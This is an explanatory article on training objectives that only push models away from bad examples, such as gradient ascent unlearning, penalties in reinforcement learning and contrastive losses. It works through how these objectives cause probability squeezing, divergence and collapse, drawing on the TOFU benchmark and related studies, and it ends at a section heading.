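# When training only pushes a model away from bad examples: collapse, side effects and anchors in unlearning, reinforcement learning and contrastive training

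## What an avoidance objective is and where it is used

An avoidance objective trains a neural network only to move away from given examples, outcomes or representations, without specifying what it should produce instead. Developers use such objectives to remove private or dangerous text from language models, discourage bad answers, penalise agents for accidents and keep a network's internal representations distinct. Without a specified replacement, the network may produce nonsense. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) made a chat model forget some invented author biographies purely by raising its error on them. When asked who the first president of the United States was, the model then answered "narr narr narr".

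Ordinary training gives a model a target, such as a correct next word, a correct label or an answer worth imitating, whereas an avoidance objective only pushes the model away from bad examples. Its behaviour therefore depends heavily on the rest of the training set-up. An anchor is anything that limits or directs the push, such as a bound on the loss, retained data, a frozen copy of the original model, positive examples, a fixed target, or clipping, which caps how far an update can go. Few practical methods have no anchors, and methods differ mostly in which anchors they use and what those anchors leave unprotected.

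### Prediction, loss and gradients

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities sum to one. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

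Training works with the logarithms of the probabilities. A log-probability is zero for an event that is certain and more negative for less likely ones, and the log-probabilities of successive tokens add up to that of the whole answer. The cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of a language model's error, is the log-probability of the correct next token with its sign reversed, −log p. In the toy example, the loss is about 0.8 if the text continues with "all" and about 2.5 if it continues with "that". The loss falls to zero when the correct token has a probability of one, but it has no upper limit, because every tenfold cut in the probability adds another 2.3.

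A network's behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of adjustable numbers. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Gradient descent takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, θ ← θ − η∇L, where θ is the weights, L is the loss and η is the step size. Gradient ascent reverses the sign, θ ← θ + η∇L, which raises the loss. Gradient ascent unlearning, one of the simplest avoidance objectives, applies this reversed step to the text the model should forget.

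Changing only the sign also changes how many solutions the objective has. Descent on "all" moves the model toward a single distribution, the one that gives "all" a probability of one. Ascent lowers the probability of "all", and any division of the freed probability among "the", "your" and "that" satisfies the objective equally well.

### Rewards, reference models and drift

Reinforcement learning trains a model with a score instead of a correct token. The model, called the policy, gives an answer or takes an action, and the result receives a number called the reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the basic update, the policy gradient, as Δθ ∝ Ψ ∇ log π(a|s). Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and Ψ is the score. The gradient term is the direction that makes the action more likely. A positive Ψ moves the weights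 in that direction, and a negative Ψ moves them in the opposite direction. With Ψ = −1, the update is exactly gradient ascent on the cross-entropy loss of that answer, so penalising an answer changes the weights in the same way as unlearning a sentence.

The score is often an advantage, which is the reward minus the policy's average reward, so an answer can have a negative advantage even if no reward is negative. Suppose a model gives four answers to a mathematics problem, one right (reward 1) and three wrong (reward 0), and the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other three. The right answer then has an advantage of 1, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1/3. The update lowers the probability of the wrong answers, which are therefore called negative samples.

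The source of the answers also matters. On-policy data are answers the current model has just produced, while off-policy data come from an older version or a different source. In preference training, "on-policy" is sometimes used more loosely to include answers the model gave before that stage of training began, according to *Definitions*, an appendix to Lambert's RLHF Book. The strict sense is the useful one for an avoidance objective, because fresh samples are mostly things the model still tends to write, whereas an answer from an old dataset may already be extremely unlikely when training next pushes the model away from it.

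To measure drift, developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before the training, called the reference model, and compare its probabilities with the current model's. They usually use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), which is zero when the distributions P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. With the four-word probabilities above as P and an even split of 0.25 each as Q, it is about 0.17; with P and Q swapped, it is about 0.20. Engineers often call it a distance, but this asymmetry means it is not a true one, as Lambert acknowledged in a correction to a lecture. A KL penalty in the reward or the loss discourages drift and so acts as an anchor. The penalty has become less common, and according to Lambert, many set-ups for training reasoning models switch it off entirely.

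### Where avoidance objectives occur

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular material, the forget set, while preserving the model's behaviour on other examples, the retain set. One motive is privacy. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but EDPB (2025), a report on the European Data Protection Board's website, notes that models often memorise their training data and describes the available unlearning techniques as early-stage research. Another motive is copyright. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports a November 2025 judgment, in a case about song lyrics, that memorisation inside a language model is itself an act of reproduction. A third is the risk from hazardous knowledge, such as how to overcome the practical obstacles to making a biological weapon.

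The clean solution would be to retrain the model from scratch without the forget set. That usually costs too much for a large model, so researchers adjust the existing one. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey, write the objective behind most optimisation-based methods as a weighted sum:

J = λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r + γΩ

L_f is a loss that drives forgetting, L_r is the ordinary loss on retained data, and Ω is a penalty for moving away from the original model. In gradient ascent unlearning, L_f is the negative of the cross-entropy loss on the forget set. Setting λ_r and γ to zero removes the L_r and Ω terms, which are called anchors, and leaves a pure avoidance objective.

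Gradient ascent is used for unlearning because it approximately reverses the original training. Another survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), states that ascent on the forget set is not an inverse of that training. The reversal is inexact because the original steps started from different weights and the model has since learned from much other data. Some unlearning requests include a replacement answer, which acts as an anchor. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this targeted unlearning. Only non-targeted unlearning, which requires only forgetting, fits the definition of an avoidance objective.

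Preference training is usually the last stage of building a chat model. Jurafsky and Martin describe a sequence in which a model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, then learns to follow instructions from examples of good responses, and finally trains on pairs of responses that people have marked as accepted or rejected. Hamdan and Yuret (2025) point out in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* that a model is trained on negative examples only at this last stage. A widely used method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), raises the likelihood of the accepted response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a reference model. It pushes the model away from the rejected response and uses the accepted one as an anchor. The anchor is loose because the loss depends on the gap between the two responses, which can widen even while both become less likely.

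In reinforcement learning, avoidance objectives take the form of penalties. A robot may lose points for each collision, or a language model for each wrong answer. Normally there is also a reward for success, which gives the model something to aim for. Without that reward, the best possible outcome is to incur no penalty, and the model may be able to achieve that without doing anything useful.

Contrastive learning applies the push to embeddings, the vectors with which a network represents its inputs. Typically, the network receives two altered versions of one photograph, and the loss pulls their vectors together while pushing the vectors of different photographs apart. Both parts of the loss are necessary, because the network could satisfy the first alone by giving every photograph the same vector, and the second alone by scattering the vectors without regard to what the photographs show.

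### Why anyone trains on bad examples alone

The main reason for training this way is that it takes less money and computing. *Large Language Model Unlearning*, by Yao, Xu and Liu, argues that harmful responses are much easier to collect than helpful ones. Users report them, red teams (testers who try to provoke bad behaviour) find them in bulk, and much of the work can be automated. Good responses often need a paid human writer. On OPT-1.3B, a small language model, gradient ascent took about 2% of the time needed for a full run of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a learned measure of people's preferences. Gradient ascent cut the share of harmful answers to the prompts it trained on from 47% to 1%, compared with 4% for RLHF.

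Those figures overstate how well the method worked. The share of distinct tokens in the output, a measure of diversity, fell from 0.79 to 0.12 on the same prompts, while RLHF raised it to 0.87. Across the models that Yao and colleagues tested, the replies to harmful prompts were mostly blanks or nonsense. They expected this, writing that with only negative examples "we have no information about what a desirable output would look like." Their method included an anchor, a KL penalty that kept the model close to its original answers, but applied it only to ordinary questions. A separate scoring model rated OPT-1.3B's answers to those questions only slightly lower than before.

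Bad examples can also carry information that good ones lack. Patrick Winston argued in 1970 that a learner gains most from near-misses, cases that almost fit a concept. Hamdan and Yuret tested a similar idea on multiple-choice science questions with Mistral-7B, an open language model. Fine-tuning one copy on correct answers raised accuracy from 60% to 66%. They then trained a second copy on wrong answers. For each question, they chose the option that the first copy rated most highly relative to the second, which raised accuracy to 81%. Doubling the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 percentage points, while each doubling of correct answers added less than one on average. Plausible wrong answers helped more than irrelevant ones.

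This is good evidence that negative examples are informative, but weaker evidence for avoidance objectives. The second copy was trained by ordinary gradient descent with the wrong answers as its targets, and the two sets of scores were compared only afterwards, so training never pushed any weights away from the wrong answers. A drawback of this method is that the combined system can rank given options but cannot easily write text.

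### Divergence and unwanted optima

Avoidance objectives fail in two ways that call for different treatment. The first is divergence, which occurs when the objective has no minimum. Gradient ascent unlearning in effect minimises log p, where p is the probability of the unwanted text. As p falls from one in a hundred to one in a million to one in a billion, log p falls from −4.6 to −13.8 to −20.7, and it can keep falling without limit. The optimiser keeps lowering it long after the text has stopped appearing in practice, changing weights that the model's other abilities also depend on. The result therefore depends on when training stops, even if nobody chose that point carefully. The end state is collapse, which Huang and colleagues define as a model giving nearly all its probability to the same output in almost every context, a description that fits "narr narr narr" well.

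An unwanted optimum occurs when the objective has a best solution and training finds it, but nobody wanted that solution. Zhang and colleagues mention a model that simply outputs "I don't know", which in a certain sense has forgotten very well but is useless. A robot that loses points for collisions and gains none for arriving scores best by never moving. In both cases the optimisation has worked properly, and the training curves would probably look healthy.

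A smaller step size, an earlier stop or a floor under the loss can help prevent divergence. None of these helps the motionless robot, which already has the highest possible score and needs some information about where to go. A floor may even replace divergence with the robot's problem, because a bounded loss that concerns only the unwanted text is minimized by any model that no longer produces it, including useless ones. Yao and colleagues faced both problems. Their forgetting loss had no lower bound, so divergence was a real risk. But they were aiming for a harmful-answer rate of zero, which a model can reach by returning empty strings, and they did obtain blank replies.

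## What one push away from an example does to the model's probabilities

An avoidance objective doesn't specify which tokens should become more likely when the unwanted one becomes less likely. In practice, the softmax function determines this. When the unwanted token is already fairly unlikely, a gradient step usually moves its lost probability to whichever token was most likely beforehand, along with some probability from the remaining tokens.

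### The update to the logits

The easiest case to analyse is a free table of logits: a single context, with one number per token that training can adjust independently of everything else. Let z_j be the logit of token j, p_j its probability, and y the unwanted token. Softmax gives

log p_y = z_y − log Σ_k e^(z_k)

Raising z_y slightly raises the first term by the same amount and the second by p_y times as much, so log p_y changes at the rate 1 − p_y. Raising any other logit z_j affects only the second term, so log p_y changes at the rate −p_j. Minimising log p_y by gradient descent with step size η therefore changes the logits as follows:

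z_y ← z_y − η(1 − p_y)

z_j ← z_j + ηp_j for every other token j

The unwanted token's logit falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to its current probability.

Suppose the tokens A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.10, 0.60, 0.25 and 0.05, and A is unwanted. A step of size 1 away from A lowers its logit by 0.90 and raises those of B, C and D by 0.60, 0.25 and 0.05. Softmax turns the new logits into probabilities of about 0.027, 0.725, 0.213 and 0.035. C and D become less likely, even though the step penalised only A and their logits rose. B's probability rises by 0.125, of which 0.073 came from A and 0.052 from C and D.

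C and D lose probability because B's logit rises so much more than theirs. If the step had only lowered A's logit, far enough to bring A's probability to 0.027, B, C and D would all have gained, ending at 0.649, 0.270 and 0.054. Gradient descent lowers A's logit and raises the others at the same time. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), a paper on honesty in unlearned models, notes that either change can make a token less likely.

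A simple rule shows which tokens gain. The relative change in a token's probability is roughly the change in its logit minus the average change in all the logits, weighted by probability. For a small step, that average is η(Σ_k p_k² − p_y), so token j gains only if

p_j > Σ_k p_k² − p_y

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.435 − 0.10 = 0.335, which B exceeds and C does not. For the full step of size 1, the threshold is slightly higher, 0.41.

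### The squeezing effect

In the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, which draws on joint work with Danica Sutherland, Ren (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. If the model is a table with a separately adjustable logit for each token, the push always makes the unwanted token less likely and the most likely of the remaining tokens more likely. Ren describes the other effects as trends. Among the remaining tokens, likely ones tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it. The squeeze also tends to be stronger when the distribution is sharply peaked or the unwanted token was already improbable.

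The rule above explains all of these trends. If every token is equally likely, the threshold is zero and all the other tokens gain equally. If one of the other tokens holds nearly all the probability, Σp² is close to 1 and only that token can exceed the threshold. The unwanted token's own probability is subtracted from Σp², so penalising a likely token lowers the threshold for all the others. Had B been the unwanted token in the example, the threshold would have been negative, and the same step would have raised A, C and D, giving probabilities of 0.125, 0.454, 0.362 and 0.059 for A, B, C and D.

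Ren explains the effect through the denominator of the softmax function. Enlarging the denominator makes the unwanted token less likely, and because the exponential function is steepest at high values, raising the largest logit enlarges it most. When the unwanted token is very rare, the effect on the other tokens hardly depends on which token it is, because the logit of each other token j rises by ηp_j regardless. At a given point in the text, pushing a model away from an obscure misspelling would therefore have almost the same visible effect as pushing it away from an obscure insult. Both would make the model more likely to write what it would have written anyway.

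Repeating the step compounds the squeeze, as the example shows when the step size stays at 1:

| Steps taken | A (unwanted) | B | C | D | log p of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.050 | −2.3 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.725 | 0.213 | 0.035 | −3.6 |
| 2 | 0.0056 | 0.829 | 0.146 | 0.020 | −5.2 |
| 3 | 0.0010 | 0.909 | 0.081 | 0.010 | −6.9 |
| 5 | 0.00002 | 0.983 | 0.015 | 0.002 | −10.7 |

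After two or three steps, A is already unlikely enough for most purposes. Between the third and fifth steps, B's probability rises by another 0.075. Only about a hundredth of that comes from A, and the rest comes from C and D, which may have been good continuations.

A positive example can cancel the squeeze, but only in the same context. If training raises log p for a good token and lowers it for a bad one with equal step size η, the terms in p_j cancel, so the good token's logit rises by η and the bad token's falls by η. Two whole answers rarely share the same context throughout. If one starts with "I think" and the other with "I don't believe", each later token follows different text, and the cancellation weakens.

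Ren tested whether the squeeze builds up over repeated updates, using a small model that predicts each token from the one before it, with a vocabulary of 16. The training sequences were random, with every token equally likely, so any concentration in the model's predictions had to come from the updates themselves. Training on positive sequences alone made the predictions flatter. Adding negative sequences of the same length and weight made them noticeably more peaked, although the most likely token sometimes changed during training. Each positive update raises the probability of whichever token comes next in the data, while each negative update mostly raises the probability of the token that is already most likely.

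There is some evidence of squeezing in language models too. When Ren trained small models with DPO, their confidence fell for almost all the answers Ren tracked, including the preferred ones, and rose for a sequence made up of the model's own top choice at each position. Squeezing predicts this pattern, but DPO trains on good and bad answers together, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the negative push.

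### A push that does not fade

The log p values in the last column of the table fall faster as training goes on. The first step lowers log p by 1.3, and later steps lower it by nearly 2, because each later step lowers A's logit by almost 1 and raises B's by almost 1. Nothing in the objective stops this, because log p has no lower bound.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) attributes the gibberish that follows gradient ascent to the lack of a bound on log p, arguing that this removes any incentive to preserve the original model. A bounded loss on the forget set alone would not provide that incentive either. The problem specific to log p is that the push stays strong even after the unwanted output has become unlikely. The push on the unwanted logit is η(1 − p), which is 0.9η when p is 0.1 and 0.999η when p is 0.001.

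As p falls, the push on a single logit doesn't shrink, but it never exceeds the step size. Some papers describe this behaviour as an exploding gradient. *RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training on a model's right and wrong answers together, proves that the derivative of the log penalty with respect to p grows as 1/p. But training changes p through the logits, and moving a logit changes p at the rate p(1 − p), which cancels the 1/p and leaves 1 − p.

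An objective that penalises p itself behaves differently. Its gradient is the gradient of log p multiplied by p, so the unwanted logit falls by ηp(1 − p) and every other logit j rises by ηp·p_j. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive this update for a model penalised for wrong answers to mathematics problems. With a step size of 1, the two pushes on the unwanted logit compare as follows:

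| Probability of the unwanted token | Penalising log p | Penalising p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000999 |

At a probability of 0.001, penalising log p pushes 1,000 times harder than penalising p. The push from penalising p fades as p falls, and the loss has a minimum because p cannot go below zero. Liu and colleagues penalise p for this reason, keeping the logarithm for right answers and replacing it with p for wrong ones. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) attributes excessive forgetting to the 1/p factor and proposes much the same remedy, weighting each token's log-likelihood by the model's confidence in that token. If training treats the weight as a constant, the resulting gradient is exactly the gradient of p.

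On-policy training gets the same factor from sampling. When the model samples a wrong token, the token gets the full push of 1 − p, but the model samples it only a fraction p of the time, so the average push is p(1 − p).

Penalising p does not remove the squeeze. One step from the original example gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.088, 0.616, 0.248 and 0.049, so C and D still lose a little. For a single unwanted token, the two objectives push in the same direction, and with small enough steps they follow the same path at different speeds. Bringing A down to 0.001 therefore lowers C and D by the same amount under either objective. The advantage of penalising p is that training nearly stops around that point instead of carrying on.

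Two practical details can change how much the push fades. The formula in *RIFT* uses the probability of the whole answer, whereas Zhu and colleagues average over the probabilities of individual tokens. A 100-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.9 has a probability of only about 0.00003, so a penalty on the whole answer would barely move the model. The choice of optimiser can reduce the fading. Liu and colleagues use AdamW, a common choice that rescales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients. If all the gradients in a run shrink together, AdamW undoes part of the shrinkage.

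### How the push reaches other inputs

In a free table, a push in one context doesn't change the logits in any other. A network computes all its logits from the same weights, so a push in one context can change the logits in others. The simplest model of this represents each input by a fixed list of numbers, its feature vector h, and computes the logits as z = Wh, where W is a matrix of trainable weights. One step on an input changes its logits by the same amount as in the free table, multiplied by the squared length of h. For another input, with feature vector h′, the free-table change is instead multiplied by the inner product h·h′, a measure of how similar the two vectors are.

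Suppose that the four-token example describes one prompt, and that at a second prompt A is the right answer and the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.70, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05. Both prompts' feature vectors have length 1, and their inner product is 0.5. One step against A at the first prompt lowers A's probability at the second from 0.70 to 0.56. After five steps, A has fallen to 0.06 and B has risen from 0.10 to 0.69. B rises the most, despite starting as the third most likely token at the second prompt, because each step raises the other tokens' logits in proportions set by the first prompt, where B was the most likely alternative to A. Catastrophic collapse can happen the same way on a larger scale, when training on one prompt makes the same token dominant at prompts that were not used in training.

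For a real network, Ren gives a more general approximation, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, states for a single token:

Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x)

Here x is the input in the training step and x′ is any other input. G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at x. For an unwanted token y, its entry is 1 − p_y for that token and −p_j for each other token j. K measures how much a weight change that moves the logits at x also moves the logits at x′. A converts logit changes into changes in log-probability. Spillover to x′ is therefore greatest when the push is strong (large G) and the two inputs are similar as measured by K. For longer answers, the formula sums the contributions of all the tokens.

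In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) apply a version of this formula to models that handle both images and text. They conclude that wrong answers to which a model already gives very low probability can still produce large, poorly directed updates, even though the model learns almost nothing from them. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* reports direct signs of spillover in unlearning. It uses gradients to measure how each update affects performance, and finds that during gradient ascent the harm to performance on data outside the forget set closely tracks the forgetting in size and timing.

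In a real network, as in the free table, a small enough step lowers the probability of the unwanted token unless the gradient is zero, and the push at the logits is still 1 − p. But the leading token is no longer guaranteed to gain. That guarantee requires each logit to respond only to its own push, as in the free table and the fixed-feature model. When the feature vectors can also change, lowering one token tends to lower others that the network represents similarly, which may include the leading token. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defends the fixed-feature model on the grounds that several of its phenomena also appear when developers fine-tune real language models. Squeezing is therefore reasonable to expect in a network, but not certain.

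### Growing logits, weights and gradients

For log p to fall without limit, something inside the network has to grow without limit. *Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) identifies what grows in a multilayer perceptron trained by pure gradient ascent on the cross-entropy loss, with no retained data. A multilayer perceptron is a stack of layers that each multiply their input by a weight matrix and, except for the last, apply a simple nonlinear function.

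The analysis starts with the lemma that if the loss goes to infinity, so does the size of the logits. Let m be the largest amount by which any other logit exceeds the unwanted token's. With C possible tokens, the loss always lies between m and log(1 + Ce^m). The loss can therefore grow without limit only if m does, which requires the size of the logits to grow without limit too.

A theorem then shows how this growth affects the last layer, where the logits are the product of the weights W and the activations a from the layer before. The size of the logits is at most the size of W times the size of a, so if the activations stay bounded, the weights must grow without limit. If the activations do not stay bounded, the gradient for W becomes arbitrarily large at some steps, because it is the product of the activations and the logit gradient, which does not shrink to zero under ascent. The gradient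 on the weights can therefore explode even though the push on the logits is limited in size.

Another theorem shows that gradients also explode in earlier layers, under stronger assumptions. The last activations must stay bounded, the layers in between must not cancel the signal passing back through them, and the logit gradient must keep a fixed share of its length in the direction that the last weight matrix amplifies most. Garg and colleagues call these conditions standard and reasonable, but the proof appears to need slightly more. They require only that the signal through the middle layers be above zero at every step, so it could still shrink towards zero and offset the growth of the weights.

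All of these results depend on the loss going to infinity, which may not be possible. If developers freeze the last weight matrix and the network bounds its final activations, the same inequality limits the logits and therefore the loss. That limit may be too high to help in practice, since a model can become useless long before reaching it.

The experiments suggest that the growth matters in training runs of ordinary length. Garg and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small language model, to forget some invented authors over 1,000 iterations. They trained only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen original weights, and combined gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on retained data. The retained data did not anchor the weights, and the size of the gradients still reached about 100,000. When they passed the adapter weights through a sine function, which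 keeps each one between −1 and 1, the size stayed between about 10 and 100. A score for the model's remaining usefulness fell from 0.52 to 0.28 with the ordinary adapters but stayed at 0.52 with the bounded ones.

Because both runs used the same forgetting loss, they are fairly good evidence that unchecked weight growth causes much of the damage. The evidence is not conclusive, because the sine function also changes which updates an adapter can express. The spillover formula is also less reliable when gradients are that large, because it leaves out terms that grow with the square of both the step size and the logits' sensitivity to the weights. It is therefore more reliable for the first pushes than for a model that is already collapsing.

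## How unlearning by gradient ascent collapses

Zhang and colleagues describe the rationale for gradient ascent unlearning, which is that reversing the training on the forget set should produce roughly the same model as training on the retain set alone. This can hold for a single step in a simple model, but it fails over longer runs because the weights don't retrace the path they took in training and the objective doesn't specify when to stop.

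### Why ascent does not retrace the training

*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, one step of gradient ascent on a training example unlearns it in linear models and two-layer networks. Intuitively, a trained model often fits its examples too closely, and one step of the right size removes the excess fit.

Many steps are different, partly because the retrained model may have parameters that the original model never passed through. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) constructs a small example with two patterns that a model could use. One pattern, a shortcut, predicts the label throughout the data. The other is more complex and predicts the right label in the retain set but the opposite label in the forget set. The inputs are scaled so that these two effects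 cancel, so a model trained on everything learns only the shortcut. A model retrained without the forget set learns the complex pattern and comes to rely on it so heavily that the shortcut is negligible by comparison, even if the forget set was a tiny fraction of the data. Undoing old steps cannot produce this retrained model, because the original model never learned the complex pattern. Ascent does eventually reach the same balance between the two patterns, since pushing away from the forget set favours the complex one, but it can take almost as long as retraining from scratch.

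A more ordinary mismatch arises when the forget set resembles the rest of the data. Suppose a developer has to delete 1,000 photographs that are a random sample of the training set. A modern classifier retrained without them would still label them very well, about as well as any other new photographs. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a random forget set of n examples, the probability of a gap of at least ε between the retrained model's accuracy on that set and its test accuracy is at most 2exp(−2nε²). With 1,000 photographs and a gap of five percentage points, the bound is about 1.3%. Ascent nevertheless keeps lowering accuracy on the photographs, to well below a retrained model's level. Accuracy on the remaining photographs falls too, because they resemble the ones being forgotten.

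Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also analyse a logistic regression in which forgotten and retained examples share features. For some sizes of forget set, the procedure moves away from the retrained solution from the start, even when it combines ascent with ordinary training on the retained examples, so leaving the model unchanged is better than stopping the procedure at any point.

### The TOFU benchmark

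Researchers need a retrained model to measure how far an unlearned model is from it, but retraining a large pretrained model usually takes too much compute. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark from 2024, avoids this problem by using invented facts. It contains profiles of 200 fictitious authors, each consisting of 20 question-answer pairs written by GPT-4. These authors don't appear in any pretraining data, so a model can learn about them only through fine-tuning. Researchers can therefore produce the retrained model with much less compute, by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the retain set. The standard tasks are to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (40, 200 or 400 question-answer pairs).

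Forget quality, one of TOFU's two main scores, measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the retrained one on the forget set. For each question, a "truth ratio" compares the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers with the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two models' distributions of truth ratios. Forget quality is the test's p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues treat a value above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting.

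Model utility measures what the model can still do. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) describes a score that combines the wording of the model's answers, its output probabilities and its truth ratios, each calculated separately for questions about retained authors, real authors and world knowledge. Utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

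A p-value above 0.05 is fairly weak evidence, because it means only that the test found no clear difference, and a test with few questions can miss large differences. With 40 questions, the two cumulative distributions must differ by about 0.30 at their widest point for the p-value to fall below 0.05, compared with about 0.11 for 300 questions, the most that Zhang and colleagues used. The test is therefore much easier to pass when forgetting 1% of the authors than when forgetting 10%.

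### From a brief peak to gibberish

Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat, an open chat model that they had fine-tuned on all 200 authors. They used up to 32 question-answer pairs per step and averaged the results over five runs. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth step, after fewer than 200 pairs counting repeats, and then fell steeply. On the 5% and 10% tasks, forget quality also rose and fell, but never reached 0.05. Utility quickly dropped to zero.

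The collapsed model answered "narr narr narr" to many questions besides the one about the first president, including what kind of books a retained author writes and what a forgotten author's parents did for a living.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to how fast gradient ascent moves the model, since the push does not weaken as the unwanted answer becomes unlikely. They prove a version of this for logistic regression when the forget examples are nearly unrelated to one another. They measure the model's distance from its original weights by how much the logits on the forget examples have changed. After t steps of size η on n examples, this distance is proportional to ηt/√n. This steady movement explains the brief peak, because the model may first approach the retrained model and then move past it.

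Gradient ascent pushes a model past the point that retraining would reach, as Yin, Liu and colleagues found in experiments on TOFU (*Crossing the Margin Cliff*, July 2026). They measured the log-probability of the right token minus that of the strongest wrong one, at the point in each answer where the model was least certain. For a retrained Llama-3.2-1B, this margin averaged −4.0 on the authors in the 10% forget set, so the strongest wrong token was typically about 55 times as likely as the right one. Under gradient ascent, the margin fell below this level and kept falling. The loss on retained data exploded within tens of steps, utility reached 0.000 and the output turned to noise. Utility is a harmonic mean, so one failed component is enough to make it zero, but the noise in the output suggests that the damage was general. Yin and colleagues left gradient ascent out of their main comparison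 of 14 methods, calling it "a degenerate boundary case, not a method".

Image generators fail in a similar way. *UNO* (2025) describes a model that draws handwritten digits and was trained to forget the digit 1. After 49 steps of gradient ascent, it had stopped drawing 1s, but it could no longer draw the other digits either.

### Why stopping early is unreliable

The obvious remedy is to stop training near the peak, which Zhang and colleagues note is often necessary with gradient ascent. But they found that the right moment varied from case to case with no clear pattern. The forget loss can't be used to find the peak, because it rises both before and after it. Yao and colleagues, who wanted to suppress harmful answers rather than imitate a retrained model, deliberately continued for three to five times as many batches after the loss had become abnormally high.

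Forget quality does peak, but computing it requires the retrained model. A developer with a real deletion request doesn't have that model, and wouldn't need unlearning if they did. Benchmark results can hide this problem. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues plotted each method at the epoch where its forget quality was highest, so even gradient ascent benefited from a stopping point chosen using the retrained model.

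Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tested how much such choices matter, using a small image classifier (ResNet-9) and CIFAR-10 photographs. They ran gradient ascent with many combinations of settings and compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. No run showed any sign of unlearning on the forget set with the most influential images. When the forget set was just 10 random images, some runs appeared to succeed, but only with the right learning rate and stopping time. Picking those runs after seeing their scores is biased, and almost any method would seem to work with a small enough forget set and enough settings to try. There is also evidence that images unlearn at different rates. If so, any single stopping time is too early for some and too late for others.

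A run that stops before the model collapses may not have forgotten much. In a comparison on TOFU by Huang and colleagues, gradient ascent lowered the utility of Llama-2-7B only from 0.635 to 0.633, but forget quality was only 0.014.

### Why a zero score after collapse is not evidence of forgetting

*Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, May 2026) reports the opposite problem, a score that looked perfect. Li, Fan and Zhuang taught a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, facts about 60 invented authors. They then had it unlearn them, to test whether facts that disappear from the answers survive in the reasoning. After 100 steps of gradient ascent, the model still completed about 87% of the distinctive phrases it had memorised, both in its reasoning and in its answers. After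 400 steps, both rates were exactly zero on all 360 test prompts, and they were still zero at 800 and 1,600 steps. The rates fell to zero in the same way in a control model that had learned the authors with the reasoning left blank.

Every prompt was about a forgotten author, so a score of zero could mean either that the model had cleanly forgotten the authors or that it could produce only noise. The zeros also left the audit without the contrast it needed between reasoning and answers, in both the main and control arms. Li and colleagues interpret the zeros as catastrophic collapse and call them uninformative for their question. Better evidence of forgetting would be a model that fails on forgotten material but still answers comparable questions about retained material.

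Low scores on TOFU have been similarly misleading. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) tested Llama-3.2 models on a series of deletion requests, and those trained with plain gradient ascent collapsed as the requests accumulated. Their output matched the forgotten answers less than the output of other methods did, but only because the models had collapsed.

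A score of zero is usually the wrong target. Huang and colleagues measured how much of the correct answers' wording each model reproduced. A Llama-2-7B retrained without data on the forgotten authors still scored 0.41 on questions about them, probably because a fluent wrong guess about someone's parents or birthplace shares much of its phrasing with the correct answer. A model that scores zero is therefore further from the retrained model than one that scores 0.41. It may also be worse for privacy. Yin and colleagues found that their own unlearning method can lower a model's confidence on the removed text so much that the low confidence helps identify what was removed.

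### Subtracting a learned weight change

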